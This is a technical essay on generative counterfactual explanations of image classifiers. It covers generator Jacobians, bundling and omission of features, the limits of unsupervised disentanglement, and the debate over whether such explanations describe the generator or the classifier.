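Changing the latent code z changes the image G(z), which can change the classifier's score f(G(z)). Nothing else differs between the two runs, so any change in the score is an effect of the edit. This is true even if an edit meant to change a patient's apparent sex also makes a disease look more severe. But the effect depends on both the generator and the classifier, and an analyst usually wants to know about f alone, for example whether it responds to sex or to disease.

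Without further assumptions, a changed score shows only that f responds to at least one thing that differs between the two pictures. An unchanged score shows even less, because two effects may have cancelled out or the edit may not have changed the property that f uses.

### What passes through the generator

The chain rule shows how much of f's behaviour a latent edit can reveal. A small change to one latent number z_k moves each pixel xⱼ at the rate ∂Gⱼ/∂z_k, and each pixel moves the score at the rate ∂f/∂xⱼ. Adding up over all pixels gives

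∂f(G(z))/∂z_k = Σⱼ (∂f/∂xⱼ) · (∂Gⱼ/∂z_k).

The rates ∂Gⱼ/∂z_k form a matrix J, the Jacobian of the generator, with one row for each pixel and one column for each latent number. In matrix form, the latent gradient is the transposed Jacobian times the input gradient:

∇_z f(G(z)) = Jᵀ ∇ₓf.

Each entry of the latent gradient is the rate at which the score changes as the picture moves along one column of J. *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (2025), which studies attacks that reconstruct private training data, interprets the gradient in the same way. Any part of ∇ₓf perpendicular to every column of J contributes nothing to the latent gradient.

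In the earlier two-pixel example, G(z) = (z, z) and f(x) = 10x₁ − 9x₂. The only column of J is (1, 1), so the latent gradient is 10 − 9 = 1. It would also be 1 for f(x) = x₁ and f(x) = x₂, so we cannot distinguish the three classifiers from the latent gradient. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels and a code of 512 numbers, the latent gradient gives 512 equations in 150,528 unknown partial derivatives of f, one for each input value.

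A small step of size λ along the latent gradient moves the picture by about λJJᵀ∇ₓf. Winkler, Leaver Fay and colleagues (2026) prove in *Diffeomorphic Optimization* that, for an invertible generator, this matches a gradient step along the surface on which the generated data lie, up to an error proportional to λ². Dombrowski, Gerken and colleagues (2022) showed in *Diffeomorphic Counterfactuals with Generative Models* that a latent step shrinks the parts of the gradient that point away from the data. This is why searching over latent codes avoids many adversarial changes.

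The matrix JJᵀ also stretches the remaining directions. Suppose G(z₁, z₂) = (3z₁, z₂) and the score rises equally fast with x₁ and x₂. The step moves x₁ nine times as far as x₂, because JJᵀ contains the squares of the rates, 3 and 1, at which G changes them. The largest visible change in a counterfactual is therefore not necessarily the one f is most sensitive to.

### Bundling

Suppose a portrait has two features, where x₁ measures how grey the hair is and x₂ how wrinkled the skin is, both relative to the average. The generator has one latent number and always changes the two features together, so G(z) = (z, z). The classifier uses only the hair:

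f(x) = σ(4x₁), with σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ).

Moving z from −0.5 to 0.5 raises the score from 0.12 to 0.88. It also makes the skin visibly more wrinkled, although f ignores wrinkles. Two other classifiers, one that uses only wrinkles and one that uses both features equally, give the same scores as f for every value of z. The last two columns of the table, which start from z = −0.5, show what would distinguish the three classifiers.

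| Classifier | Score at z = −0.5 | Score at z = 0.5 | Score if only the hair changes | Score if only the wrinkles change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ(4x₁) | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| σ(4x₂) | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| σ(2x₁ + 2x₂) | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

This generator cannot produce the pictures needed for those two columns. The edit supports the claim that greyer hair and more wrinkles together raise the score, but not a claim about either one alone. *Explaining in Style* criticises an earlier method, GANalyze, for the same problem, since GANalyze's counterfactual for a classifier of lions and cheetahs changes all the relevant attributes at once.

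A better generator could learn to change hair colour and skin texture separately if the data include some people with grey hair and smooth skin. If grey hair always occurred with wrinkled skin, even a generator that reproduced the data perfectly would still change them together.

### Omission

Now suppose G(z) = (z, 0), so every generated face has average wrinkles, and f(x) = σ(4x₂), which depends only on wrinkles. Every generated face gets a score of 0.5. The input gradient at these faces is (0, 1) and the only column of J is (1, 0), so the latent gradient is zero everywhere. An analyst who tried every latent code would never see the score change, although f gives a real face with x₂ = 0.5 a score of 0.88.

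The retinal generator that produced only images of healthy eyes is a real case, and Cohen and colleagues warn that the decoder in Latent Shift can fail in the same way.

Partial omission is harder to notice. If f(x) = σ(4x₁ + 4x₂), the same generator moves the score from 0.12 to 0.88 by changing hair colour. The analyst would correctly conclude that f uses hair colour, but the result would give no sign that f uses wrinkles just as much.

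Dombrowski and colleagues avoid omission by using a normalizing flow, a generator built from reversible steps, whose latent code is as long as the input. Its Jacobian is square and invertible, so Jᵀ∇ₓf is zero only if ∇ₓf is zero. They note that an autoencoder loses information unless it is perfectly trained and its code has as many numbers as the data have dimensions. A GAN may have no unique code for a given photograph. But flows need a lot of memory for large images, because every layer is as large as the input.

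Invertibility also guarantees less than it appears to. The generator G(z₁, z₂) = (z₁, 0.01z₂) is invertible, but raising x₂ by 0.5 requires raising z₂ by 50, far beyond any code it would have received in training. The generator G(z₁, z₂) = (z₁ + z₂, z₁ − z₂) is also invertible, but changing either latent number changes both features.

### Four conditions

A latent edit has to meet four conditions before it can explain f's decision on an input. They concern bundling, omission, the reconstruction, and the size of the edit.

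| Condition | Claim that fails without it |
|---|---|
| The reconstruction G(E(x)) gets about the same score as x | The edit explains f's decision on the original input |
| The generator can reproduce whatever f uses | f does not use properties that no edit revealed |
| Each property can change while the others stay fixed | One named property, and not something that changed with it, moved the score |
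| The edited code stays where the generator is accurate | f would respond in the same way to real inputs |

An analyst can check the first condition by running f on both pictures, but passing this check does not establish the second. For example, if G(z) = (z, 0), a face with average wrinkles, such as (0.3, 0), is reconstructed exactly and keeps its score. But G always produces average wrinkles, so no edit to z can show that more wrinkles would have raised the score.

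Equal scores also do not prove that f used the same evidence in the original and the reconstruction. If a classifier recognises tigers by either their stripes or a watermark, a reconstruction that keeps the stripes but loses the watermark can get the same score as the original, and the explanation would then miss the watermark.

An edit that fails a condition can still provide evidence about f. If f scores the reconstruction differently from the original input, the edit shows how f treats the reconstruction. If the generator omits something, a change in the score is evidence that f responds to what did change.

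### Edits that go too far

A generator's training doesn't determine its output for codes far outside the range it was trained on, and a search that follows the classifier's gradient can reach such codes. *Counterfactual Explanations via Riemannian Latent Space Traversal* (2024) finds that counterfactuals produced by ordinary gradient steps can stray from the data. In one of its examples, a flow's latent space poorly represents a dataset with a hole in the middle, so a path between two realistic inputs can pass through the hole. Under Winkler and colleagues' result, edits stay on the surface that the generator has learned, which helps only if that surface matches the data.

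One remedy is to measure a latent step Δz by how much it changes the picture, using the squared length

Δzᵀ Jᵀ M J Δz,

where the matrix M determines how much each change to the pixels counts. The search then avoids small latent steps that greatly alter the picture. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) show in *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* that the choice of M matters. They used StyleGAN2 to change the decisions of classifiers of animal photographs, and measured whether each result resembled real pictures of the target class. Their semantic margin is positive if the result lies among such pictures in the feature space of a network trained to resist adversarial changes.

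| Method | What measures the size of a change | Decisions changed | Semantic margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| REVISE | Pixel distance, with ordinary latent steps | 98% | −0.48 |
| VSGD | Nothing, with ordinary latent steps | 92% | −0.14 |
| RSGD | Pixel distance, through J | 96% | 0.03 |
| RSGD-C | Features of the classifier being explained, through J | 94% | 0.05 |
| PCG | Features of a network trained to resist adversarial changes, through J | 95% | 0.74 |

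REVISE changed the most decisions and had the lowest margin, so the share of changed decisions is a poor guide to whether a method produces meaningful counterfactuals. PCG, which Zaher and colleagues propose, starts with a path from the original photograph's code to the code of a real picture of the target class, then pulls the end of the path back towards the original while keeping the new classification. The test favours PCG because PCG starts from a real example of the target class and uses the same kind of features as the margin. Still, the other four methods did badly enough that their changed decisions are weak evidence about recognisable properties.

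Zaher and colleagues also warn that a powerful generator can produce adversarial changes even when its pictures look real. A changed decision with a negative margin is a fact about f, since f assigned the new class to that picture, but the analyst can't tell from it which visible property f relies on.

### Why data alone cannot separate the factors

The condition that each property can change separately is the hardest to meet without labels. Suppose the generator is ideal, G(z₁, z₂) = (z₁, z₂), with z₁ controlling grey hair and z₂ controlling wrinkles. Both are independent draws from the same bell curve. We can define two new latent numbers by rotating the old ones by 45°:

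u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2, u₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2.

The joint density of z₁ and z₂ depends only on their distance from the centre. Rotation does not change this distance, so u₁ and u₂ are also independent draws from the same bell curve. The generator

G̃(u₁, u₂) = ((u₁ − u₂)/√2, (u₁ + u₂)/√2)

therefore produces the same faces as G with the same probabilities, and no number of photographs could favour one over the other.

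G and G̃ still give different explanations of f(x) = σ(4x₁). With G, moving z₁ from −0.5 to 0.5 while z₂ is 0 raises the score from 0.12 to 0.88, and moving z₂ has no effect. With G̃, moving u₁ over the same range raises the score from 0.20 to 0.80, and moving u₂ lowers it from 0.80 to 0.20. Someone using G̃ would report two important factors, each changing both hair and wrinkles.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, prove that the problem extends beyond bell curves, where it is easiest to see. Any two or more independent factors whose distribution has a density can be recombined in infinitely many ways so that every new factor depends on every old one but the overall distribution stays the same. Recovering the original factors requires some assumption about the model and the data.

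Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models on seven datasets with known factors, using six methods designed to separate factors without labels. The choice of method explained 37% of the variance in the separation scores, method and regularisation strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random seed. They found no reliable way to recognise a good training run without labels. When settings chosen with one score on one dataset were tested with a different score on a different dataset, they did at least as well as a random choice only 55% of the time.

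*Mechanistic Independence* (2025) warns that different training runs may encode incompatible factors if the data and the assumptions do not determine them. An analyst who trains one generator and inspects its factors may therefore get a different explanation after retraining with another random seed.

### Assumptions that make separation possible

In *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?*, Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues (2022) study which assumptions are enough to identify concepts as directions in a trained network's embedding, the list of numbers it computes for an image. In one of their examples, a classifier labels a traffic light at night "jack-o'-lantern". The explanation gives weight to darkness, and most jack-o'-lantern pictures have dark backgrounds. If the method had mixed darkness with another property, the analyst could easily have missed this shortcut.

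A method is identifiable if it provably recovers the properties that generated the data, apart from their order and scale. Independent component analysis, which looks for directions whose values are statistically independent, is identifiable if the true properties are independent, the embedding represents them linearly, and at most one of them is normally distributed. The limit on normally distributed properties is needed because of the rotation problem. Independence is a strong requirement, since properties such as age and grey hair are correlated.

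Their alternatives depend on how properties affect the image, so they also work for correlated properties. One assumes that different properties change different pixels in any given image, as a bird's wings and head might. The other requires only that the columns of the true generator's Jacobian be perpendicular and that the relative strengths of the properties' effects differ between at least two images. The second condition is needed because a sky, for example, could be split into left and right halves or into upper and lower halves, and both splits give perpendicular columns.

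Leemann and colleagues tested the methods on the embedding of a classifier of simple 3D shapes, scoring from 0 to 1 how well each direction matched one true property. When the properties were uncorrelated, independent component analysis scored 0.65 and the method based on separate pixels scored 0.37. When two properties were strongly correlated, independent component analysis scored 0.31 and the pixel-based method 0.39. The better method depended on whether the properties were correlated, which an analyst might not know, and no score was close to 1. Leemann and colleagues acknowledge that real images rarely meet their requirements exactly.

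*Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer, 2026) proves that, without labels or independence, two main conditions and some technical ones determine the factors up to their order and scaling. The columns of the generator's Jacobian must be perpendicular, and every combination of factor values must be possible. The first condition is not enough, because the columns for the rotated generator G̃ are also perpendicular. But G̃ fails the second condition. If hair and wrinkles each range from −1 to 1, their possible combinations fill a square, and after the rotation u₁ can reach 1.41 only when u₂ is 0, so some combinations of u₁ and u₂ are impossible. The theorem applies to factors with limited ranges. Normally distributed factors have no limits, so every combination remains possible after any rotation.

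Simon and colleagues trained 720 flows on artificial data that met their conditions. Ordinary flows fitted the data well but consistently failed to recover the factors, while those trained with a penalty for non-perpendicular columns often recovered them almost perfectly. The theorem doesn't contradict Locatello and colleagues, who ruled out recovery only when no such assumptions are made.

Simon and colleagues also offer a reason why variational autoencoders sometimes separate factors anyway. Adding independent noise to each latent number during training pushes the columns of J towards being perpendicular. When they replaced this noise with a more flexible kind, the average separation score on pictures of 3D shapes fell from 0.53 to 0.18. But the scores with independent noise had a standard deviation of 0.30 over ten runs, so independent noise did not guarantee separation.

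Both conditions can fail for photographs. Greying someone's hair and turning up a lamp both brighten the pixels that show the hair, so their effects on the image are not perpendicular, even though we would consider hair colour and lighting separate properties. And a dataset with no bearded women does not contain every combination of beard and sex. The other way to determine the factors is to use labels. According to *Concept Modulation Models* (2026), earlier work showed that observing an additional variable can determine the factors if the factors are independent given that variable's value and vary enough with it.

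### What the classifier's own signal adds

Training the generator with the classifier removes some of this ambiguity, because the classifier supplies information that the photographs lack. In the hair and wrinkles example, with one factor in α and one in β, the influence term of O'Shaughnessy and colleagues selects the rotation in which α controls only the hair.

O'Shaughnessy and colleagues' method does not separate the properties that f uses from one another. If f weights hair and wrinkles equally, as in f(x) = σ(2x₁ + 2x₂), the most influential single factor lies along the diagonal and changes both together. With two factors in α, rotating them does not change I(α; Y), the information they carry about the output. If the factors come from identical normal distributions, rotation also leaves the distribution of generated pictures unchanged. The researchers say they aim to separate the factors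 relevant to the classifier from the irrelevant ones, rather than to match each factor to one meaningful property.

The classifier loss in StylEx mainly discourages the generator from leaving out features the classifier uses. Suppose G(z) = (z, 0) and f(x) = σ(4x₂). A face with x₂ = 0.5 gets a score of 0.88, but its reconstruction gets 0.5. The loss is then 0.43, using natural logarithms, and it falls to zero if the generator learns to reproduce the wrinkles. But if G(z) = (z, z) and f(x) = σ(4x₁), the loss can be zero for every face. Even a person with grey hair and smooth skin gets the right score from a reconstruction with grey hair and wrinkles, so only other parts of the training could penalise the added wrinkles.

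*DISSECT* (2021), which uses a classifier's signal to generate several counterfactuals for one image, therefore adds a separate component to disentangle the concepts. It notes that doing this without labels is particularly hard. Factors can be easy to tell apart and still combine several concepts. Both factors of G̃ make skin more wrinkled, but one makes hair greyer and the other makes it darker. People could learn to distinguish these changes, as participants in the StylEx user study did with its coordinates, and still not know whether f uses the hair or the wrinkles.

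## The objection that the explanation describes the generator

Even if a generator can reproduce everything that f uses and change each property separately, its pictures may still mislead an analyst about f. Many different changes to an input usually alter the decision, but a search shows only one. Critics of generative explanations argue that the generator has too much influence over which change the search shows.

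### The argument from selection

Suppose a classifier estimates the probability that a portrait shows an old person as f(x) = σ(2x₁ + 2x₂), where x₁ measures grey hair and x₂ measures wrinkles. The classifier gives both features the same weight. A portrait at (−0.4, −0.4) scores 0.17. Three analysts, each with a different generator, follow the latent gradient from this portrait until the score reaches 0.60.

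| Generator | Hair in the final picture | Wrinkles in the final picture | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| G(z₁, z₂) = (3z₁, z₂) | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.60 |
| G(z₁, z₂) = (z₁, z₂) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.60 |
| G(z₁, z₂) = (z₁, 3z₂) | −0.3 | 0.5 | 0.60 |

The first picture shows a person whose hair has turned grey, and the last shows one whose skin has wrinkled. Omission and bundling don't explain this difference, because each generator can produce every portrait and each latent number controls one feature. Both pictures are correct examples of portraits that f labels "old", but it would be a mistake to infer from the first that f relies mainly on hair.

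The general argument has three premises:

1. Many altered versions of an input change the decision of f.
2. All of them get the target class, so the decision alone cannot determine which one the analyst sees.
3. The generator helps to determine it, along with the distance measure and the search procedure.

The content of the picture may therefore come from the generator, but the gradient of f also guides most searches, and how much each contributes will vary from case to case.

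Methods without a generator also have to select among possible counterfactuals. For the refused loan applicant, the distance measure determined whether the counterfactual changed the salary or the bank balance. But a distance measure is a short formula that the analyst chose and can report. A generator's biases come from its training data, design and random seed, and are much harder to inspect.

### Three ways to turn a 9 into a 7

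In *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*, Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023) illustrate the problem with a small network that classifies handwritten digits. They used three methods to turn one picture of a 9 into a 7. The pixel search of Wachter and colleagues returned a picture almost identical to the original. A second method, which tries to make the classifier as certain as possible, returned a picture that looked like an adversarial example. REVISE, which searches the latent codes of a variational autoencoder, returned the picture that looked most like a real 7. The network gave "seven" a very high probability in all three cases.

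A successful counterfactual always gets the target class from f, so success cannot identify the best explanation of the three. Altmeyer and colleagues therefore propose a separate standard. They call a counterfactual faithful to the degree that it is consistent with what the model has learned about the data. The formal version parallels their definition of plausibility. If t is the target class, a counterfactual x′ is

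- plausible if it is a draw from p(x | t), the distribution of real inputs in class t;
- faithful if it is a draw from p_f(x | t), the distribution of inputs in class t according to the classifier.

By this standard, the realistic 7 from REVISE could be unfaithful, because it shows what the autoencoder has learned about sevens, and the classifier may have learned something much cruder.

### Reading a distribution out of a classifier

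An ordinary classifier returns class probabilities for an input, not a probability for the input itself. To get p_f(x | t), Altmeyer and colleagues borrow a technique from energy-based models. Let s_t(x) be the logit for class t, the raw score that the network computes before converting its scores to probabilities. They treat an input as more likely the higher its logit:

p_f(x | t) ∝ exp(s_t(x)).

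Sampling starts from a random input and takes 500 small steps that raise s_t, adding a little random noise each time. The result counts as an example of class t as the classifier represents it. A counterfactual's unfaithfulness is its average distance from a set of these samples, and its implausibility is its average distance from real training examples of class t.

Their method, ECCCo, searches for the x′ that minimises

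L(f(x′), t) + λ₁ · d(x, x′) − λ₂ · s_t(x′) + λ₃ · Ω(x′).

The objective uses no separate generator. Its first term rewards reaching the target class, and its second rewards staying close to the original. The third rewards a high logit, which moves the search towards inputs that are likely under p_f. The last term penalises uncertainty. Held-out data are used to determine which labels are reasonable for x′, and the penalty grows when there is more than one.

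Altmeyer and colleagues compared methods on eight datasets. The table shows the results for one of them, a set of housing records called California Housing. Lower numbers are better. The ordinary ensemble averages five standard networks, and the joint energy ensemble averages five that were trained to generate inputs as well as classify them.

| Classifier | Method | Implausibility | Unfaithfulness |
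|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ensemble | Search on the input itself | 1.13 | 4.04 |
| Ordinary ensemble | REVISE | 0.58 | 3.96 |
| Ordinary ensemble | ECCCo | 1.94 | 3.69 |
| Joint energy ensemble | Search on the input itself | 0.99 | 1.71 |
| Joint energy ensemble | REVISE | 0.59 | 1.39 |
| Joint energy ensemble | ECCCo | 0.69 | 1.40 |

The implausibility scores support the objection better. REVISE scored 0.58 for one ensemble and 0.59 for the other, so its counterfactuals looked about equally realistic whichever classifier they explained. Its scores also matched on credit records (0.63 for both ensembles) and handwritten digits (0.301 for two different networks). By contrast, ECCCo's implausibility fell from 1.94 to 0.69 when the classifier had learned to generate data. The two ensembles were about equally accurate, at 88% and 86%, so neither their accuracy nor the realism of REVISE's counterfactuals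 would have revealed the difference between them.

The unfaithfulness scores are less damaging to REVISE. With the joint energy ensemble, REVISE and ECCCo tied. With the ordinary ensemble, ECCCo beat REVISE by 0.27, but REVISE still did slightly better than the search that used no generator. On handwritten digits, every method scored between 0.243 and 0.250, a range too narrow to support much of a conclusion.

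### What the faithfulness score measures

ECCCo leads in faithfulness partly by design, because the third term of its objective raises the same logit that the sampling procedure raises and so pushes the counterfactual in the same direction as the samples. Without that term, ECCCo's unfaithfulness for the ordinary ensemble was 4.03, practically the same as for the plain search. Without the uncertainty term, it was 3.70. Altmeyer and colleagues also tried penalising the unfaithfulness score itself, but dropped this variant because it was slow and produced less plausible counterfactuals.

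More basically, training an ordinary classifier does not determine p_f. With two classes, the probabilities depend only on the difference between the logits. Logits of 2 and 0 give the first class a probability of 0.88, and so do logits of 12 and 10, but the second pair makes the input e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely under p_f. Adding the same function of x to both logits changes no predictions, but it shifts the "faithful" counterfactuals toward inputs where that function is larger. Two classifiers that agree on every input can therefore have different faithful counterfactuals.

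The sampling can also diverge. If s_t(x) is linear, exp(s_t(x)) grows without limit in one direction, so it defines no probability distribution unless the inputs are bounded. Without bounds, where the samples end up depends on how many steps the procedure takes. Altmeyer and colleagues report a related problem with ECCCo itself, which sometimes overshoots unless they restrain the logit term.

Joint energy models largely avoid these difficulties because their training raises the logits of real inputs and lowers those of inputs sampled from the model, which makes the level of the logits meaningful. The faithfulness score is therefore most trustworthy for the joint energy ensemble, where ECCCo and REVISE did equally well, and least trustworthy for the ordinary ensemble, where ECCCo did better.

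Averaging distances can also make an input unlike any of the samples score better than the samples themselves. If the samples lie evenly around a circle of radius 1, for example, the centre has an average distance of 1 from them, while a point on the circle has an average distance of 1.27. The implausibility score has the same weakness, which may help REVISE, since autoencoders tend to produce average-looking outputs.

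A good score on other measures of faithfulness is weak evidence that the generator is accurate. *GRAIL* (2026), which explains decisions about time series, lets the user swap one generator for another. It warns that a more powerful generator can raise measured faithfulness while weakening the contrast between realistic and unrealistic edits that makes the measure meaningful. Its own generator's uncertainty estimates were inaccurate on the same kinds of data where the explanations scored as most faithful.

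### Building the edit from the classifier's own evidence

One response to the objection is to do without a generator, as Kelly and colleagues do. To explain why a classifier labelled a medical image healthy, they find a small change that makes the label "diseased". The material for the change comes from the sets of pixels that ReX identifies:

1. Collect reference images that f labels diseased, and run ReX on each.
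2. For a new image that f labels healthy, find the closest reference image.
3. List the distinct pixel values in that reference image's explanation.
4. Place a small rectangle on the new image, at the position of the explanation in the reference image. A clinician can choose another position.
5. Move every pixel in the rectangle a little towards the nearest value on the list, and run f. Keep going until the decision changes or the image passes a distance limit.
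6. If it passes the limit, start again with a larger rectangle. If no rectangle works, return nothing.
7. After a success, smooth the outline of the altered patch.

The procedure requires no extra training, uses no randomness, and lets an analyst trace every new pixel value to a particular reference image. It can also be used to answer specific questions. In one example, a classifier missed a brain tumour that a person had outlined. A clinician could place the rectangle on the tumour and see how little would have to change for the classifier to detect it. As a precaution, an analyst can run f again after step 7, because the published pseudocode smooths the patch after its last check.

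Kelly and colleagues tested the method on 560 brain MRI images and 277 photographs of skin lesions, all of which the classifiers had labelled negative, correctly or not. A counterfactual counted as a success only if it changed the decision and stayed within a set distance of the original. They measured distance in several ways, including LPIPS, which compares the features a pretrained network computes for two images, and SSIM, which compares local structure.

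The best version of the method took its pixel values from complete explanations, which are both sufficient and necessary for the decision. On the MRI images it succeeded 85% of the time with distance limits of 0.25 for LPIPS and 0.2 for SSIM. On the skin images it succeeded 67% of the time with limits of 0.48 and 0.21. At these limits it did better than a GAN, a diffusion model and a crude method that pasted the explanation into the new image. With looser limits on the skin images, all three outperformed it.

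The GAN's pictures are the most direct evidence for the objection. They changed the classifier's decision for most of the MRI images, but they resembled one another far more than the original images did. If very different scans all turn into nearly the same picture, it can hardly explain what was particular about any one of them. Kelly and colleagues conclude that the GAN had learned a simple shortcut, though they add that shortcuts in the classifier may have made this worse. The result may not extend to better generators, because the team trained the GAN with its default settings on a small dataset, and the diffusion model's MRI pictures were more varied than the originals.

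The success criterion favours the team's own method, which edits one patch and leaves every other pixel alone. A GAN or diffusion model redraws the whole image, so small reconstruction errors across the image count against it. An adversarial attack would do even better because it can usually change a decision with an invisible alteration. A high success rate within a tight limit therefore shows that the method finds small changes, but not that the changes are informative.

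Kelly and colleagues would accept part of this objection. They say that an auditor needs to know what the classifier labels as diseased, even if no doctor would agree, and that an audit should expose harmless-looking changes that produce a diagnosis. They leave to future work whether clinicians find the pictures useful.

The argument from selection also applies to their method. The nearest reference image, the position and shape of the rectangle, and the distance limit all help to determine which counterfactual appears. They acknowledge that the results depend on how varied the reference images are. The list of pixel values also discards their arrangement. If a classifier recognised tumours by a ragged border, the right shades of grey inside a rectangle might not reproduce that border. The method's advantage is that an analyst can see and change each of these choices.

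### The case for plausible pictures

Defenders of generators reply that f cannot supply a readable explanation alone. Vaeth, Fruehwald and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Example-Based Explanations*, make the point with a pair of definitions. A counterfactual x′ has to meet three conditions:

- it is close to the original, with d(x, x′) ≤ δ;
- f gives the target class the highest probability;
- it is likely under the distribution of real data, with p(x′) ≥ ε.

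An adversarial example meets the first two conditions but fails the third. The classifier f assigns the target class both to it and to an example that meets all three, so f's output can't distinguish them. The information needed to tell them apart has to come from the data, and a generator is one way to supply it.

Vaeth and colleagues guide a diffusion model with the classifier's gradient, much as DVCE does, but they start from pure noise. In one experiment, they added glasses to faces from CelebA. The table gives the change per pixel value, the classifier's confidence that the person wears glasses, and the extra information needed to encode the picture compared with the original, which is larger for less likely pictures.

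| Pictures | Distance from original | Confidence in "glasses" | Extra bits per pixel value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided by the classifier and kept close to the original | 0.6 | 99.5% | −0.4 |
| Adversarial search on pixels | 0.1 | 86.5% | +1.1 |
| Kept close to the original, without the classifier | 0.6 | 49.9% | −0.5 |

The adversarial pictures stayed much closer to the originals, but no one could see what had changed, while the glasses added to the guided pictures were clearly visible. Removing the classifier's gradient halved the average confidence, which is evidence that f influenced the result. If the generator alone had determined the content, the pictures would have been the same with or without the gradient.

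The evidence on realism is weaker, because Vaeth and colleagues measure it with the same diffusion model that generated the pictures. A picture that this model wrongly scores as typical would count as realistic. On a second, artificial dataset of sports balls, the measure hardly separated counterfactuals from adversarial examples (+0.3 and +0.4 bits).

They also propose editing a counterfactual back into the original class to narrow down which changes mattered. They call the result an affirmative example. For the faces, the distance from the counterfactual was 0.2 for the affirmative and 0.6 for the original. The difference between the affirmative and the counterfactual was enough to change the decision, so much of the original edit was unnecessary. Some of the unnecessary changes probably came from the diffusion model redrawing the face. Comparing the counterfactual with the affirmative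 therefore removes part of the generator's contribution, though the generator also drew the affirmative.

Keeping a counterfactual close to the original image does not ensure that it is realistic. In *Looking in the Mirror*, Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues (2025) trained a generator to draw counterfactuals and at first penalised it for departing from the original image. The generator learned to add invisible noise that changed the classifier's decision. They had to replace the penalty with one that also accounts for distance to real images of the target class.

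### Comparing classifiers with the same generator

A generator's influence matters less when the question is how two classifiers differ. If the image, generator, search settings and any random noise are the same for both, a difference between their counterfactuals must come from the classifiers, as in Cohen and colleagues' comparison of two heart classifiers.

The portrait example shows why this works even with a distorting generator. With G(z₁, z₂) = (3z₁, z₂), the search for f(x) = σ(2x₁ + 2x₂) changes the hair nine times as much as the wrinkles, although f weights them equally. A second classifier, σ(2x₁ + 4x₂), gives wrinkles twice the weight of hair. With the same generator, its search changes the hair 4.5 times as much as the wrinkles. Comparing the two pictures correctly shows that the second classifier gives wrinkles relatively more weight, even though either picture alone would suggest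 that the classifier depends mostly on hair.

Different pictures are evidence that the classifiers differ, but classifiers that disagree can still yield identical pictures if the generator cannot render the property on which they disagree. The classifiers also need to start from similar scores. If one is much further from changing its decision than the other, its picture will show a larger edit for that reason alone.

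### Classifiers that draw their own counterfactuals

Another reply is to make the classifier and the generator the same network. *ECINN* (Hvilshøj, Iosifidis and Assent, 2021) uses an invertible classifier, which turns an image x into a code z = h(x) and can recover the image exactly as h⁻¹(z). The network learns a mean code μ for each class during training and assigns an image to the class whose mean is nearest to the image's code.

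To explain why an image got class p and not class q, ECINN first averages the codes of all training images that the classifier assigns to each class. If Δ is the difference between the averages for q and p, the counterfactual is

x′ = h⁻¹(h(x) + αΔ).

A formula gives the α that puts the code exactly on the boundary between the classes:

α₀ = −(w·z + b) / (w·Δ), where w = μ_q − μ_p and b = −w·(μ_p + μ_q)/2.

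For example, suppose the class means are (0, 0) and (4, 0), Δ is also (4, 0), and the image has the code (1, 3). Then α₀ = 4/16 = 0.25, which moves the code to (2, 3), halfway between the classes. The second number stays at 3, so whatever it represents should be unaffected. ECINN also produces a more convincing counterfactual with α = 4/5 + α₀/2, which gives the code (4.7, 3). Each picture takes one pass through the network and one pass back, with no search.

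Hvilshøj and colleagues first tested this on data where they knew what the classifier had to use. They gave handwritten digits random labels and encoded each label in the position of a single white pixel in the top left corner. The counterfactuals moved the pixel to the position for the new class and left the digit unchanged. This is good evidence that the method can find a tiny cue unrelated to what the image appears to show.

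On photographs of faces, the counterfactuals for a lipstick classifier changed the whole face, and the changes were almost the same as those for a heavy make-up classifier. Hvilshøj and colleagues conclude that the lipstick classifier had in effect learned to detect make-up in general. This is plausible, since people who wear lipstick often wear other make-up too, but the pictures do not establish it.

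In an invertible classifier's latent code, changing one number can change several properties of the input. Suppose x₁ measures lipstick and x₂ measures eye make-up, and the network computes z₁ = x₁ and z₂ = x₂ − x₁. Only z₁ affects the decision, so the classifier ignores eye make-up. But raising z₁ by 1 while z₂ stays the same requires raising both x₁ and x₂ by 1, so the counterfactual adds eye make-up even though it had no influence on the decision. Training encourages such codes because it pushes the latent numbers to be independent within each class. If lipstick and eye make-up go together, the network can make z₂ independent of z₁ by recording only how much eye make-up exceeds the amount expected from the lipstick.

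So using the classifier's own representation removes the need for a second model but does not guarantee that every visible change affected the classifier's output. It also works only for invertible classifiers. In these tests, they were about as accurate as a standard network, with error rates of 7.4% compared with 6.6% for smiles and 4.9% compared with 5.7% for lipstick. Some of the images they produced had visible faults, especially when a mouth had to open or close.

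Chowdhury and colleagues take a middle course that works for ordinary classifiers. They treat the boundary between two classes as a mirror in the space of the classifier's final features. If z now stands for an image's features and the boundary is w·z + b = 0, the points on the way to its reflection are

z_k = z − 2k · (w·z + b)/‖w‖² · w.

At k = 0.5 the point lies on the boundary, and at k = 1 the two classes have exchanged scores. The classifier alone therefore determines where the counterfactual lies in feature space. But many images share the same features, so the generator still determines how the point looks. On larger images, the features had too little detail to produce a sharp picture, and the researchers had to give the generator information from the classifier's earlier layers as well. Much of the visible detail thus comes from the original photograph and the generator's training,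 not from the features that determine the decision.

In *Counterfactual Training*, Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026) change the classifier instead of the explanation method. During training, they repeatedly search for counterfactuals directly on the input and penalise the classifier when the finished ones differ from real examples of the target class. They also use the unfinished ones as adversarial examples that the classifier must learn to resist. This reduced the implausibility of counterfactuals by up to 90% without a generator. A developer who can still train the classifier could use this method to get counterfactuals that are both realistic and faithful, but an auditor could not, because retraining would produce a different classifier from the one that made the decision.

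### Counterfactuals made without the classifier

The objection is strongest against a method that never consults the classifier. He and Gori (2026), in *Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis*, make counterfactuals from two sets of images, such as brain scans with and without tumours. They encode each scan as a latent code for StyleGAN2 and split the code into two parts:

w = c + s.

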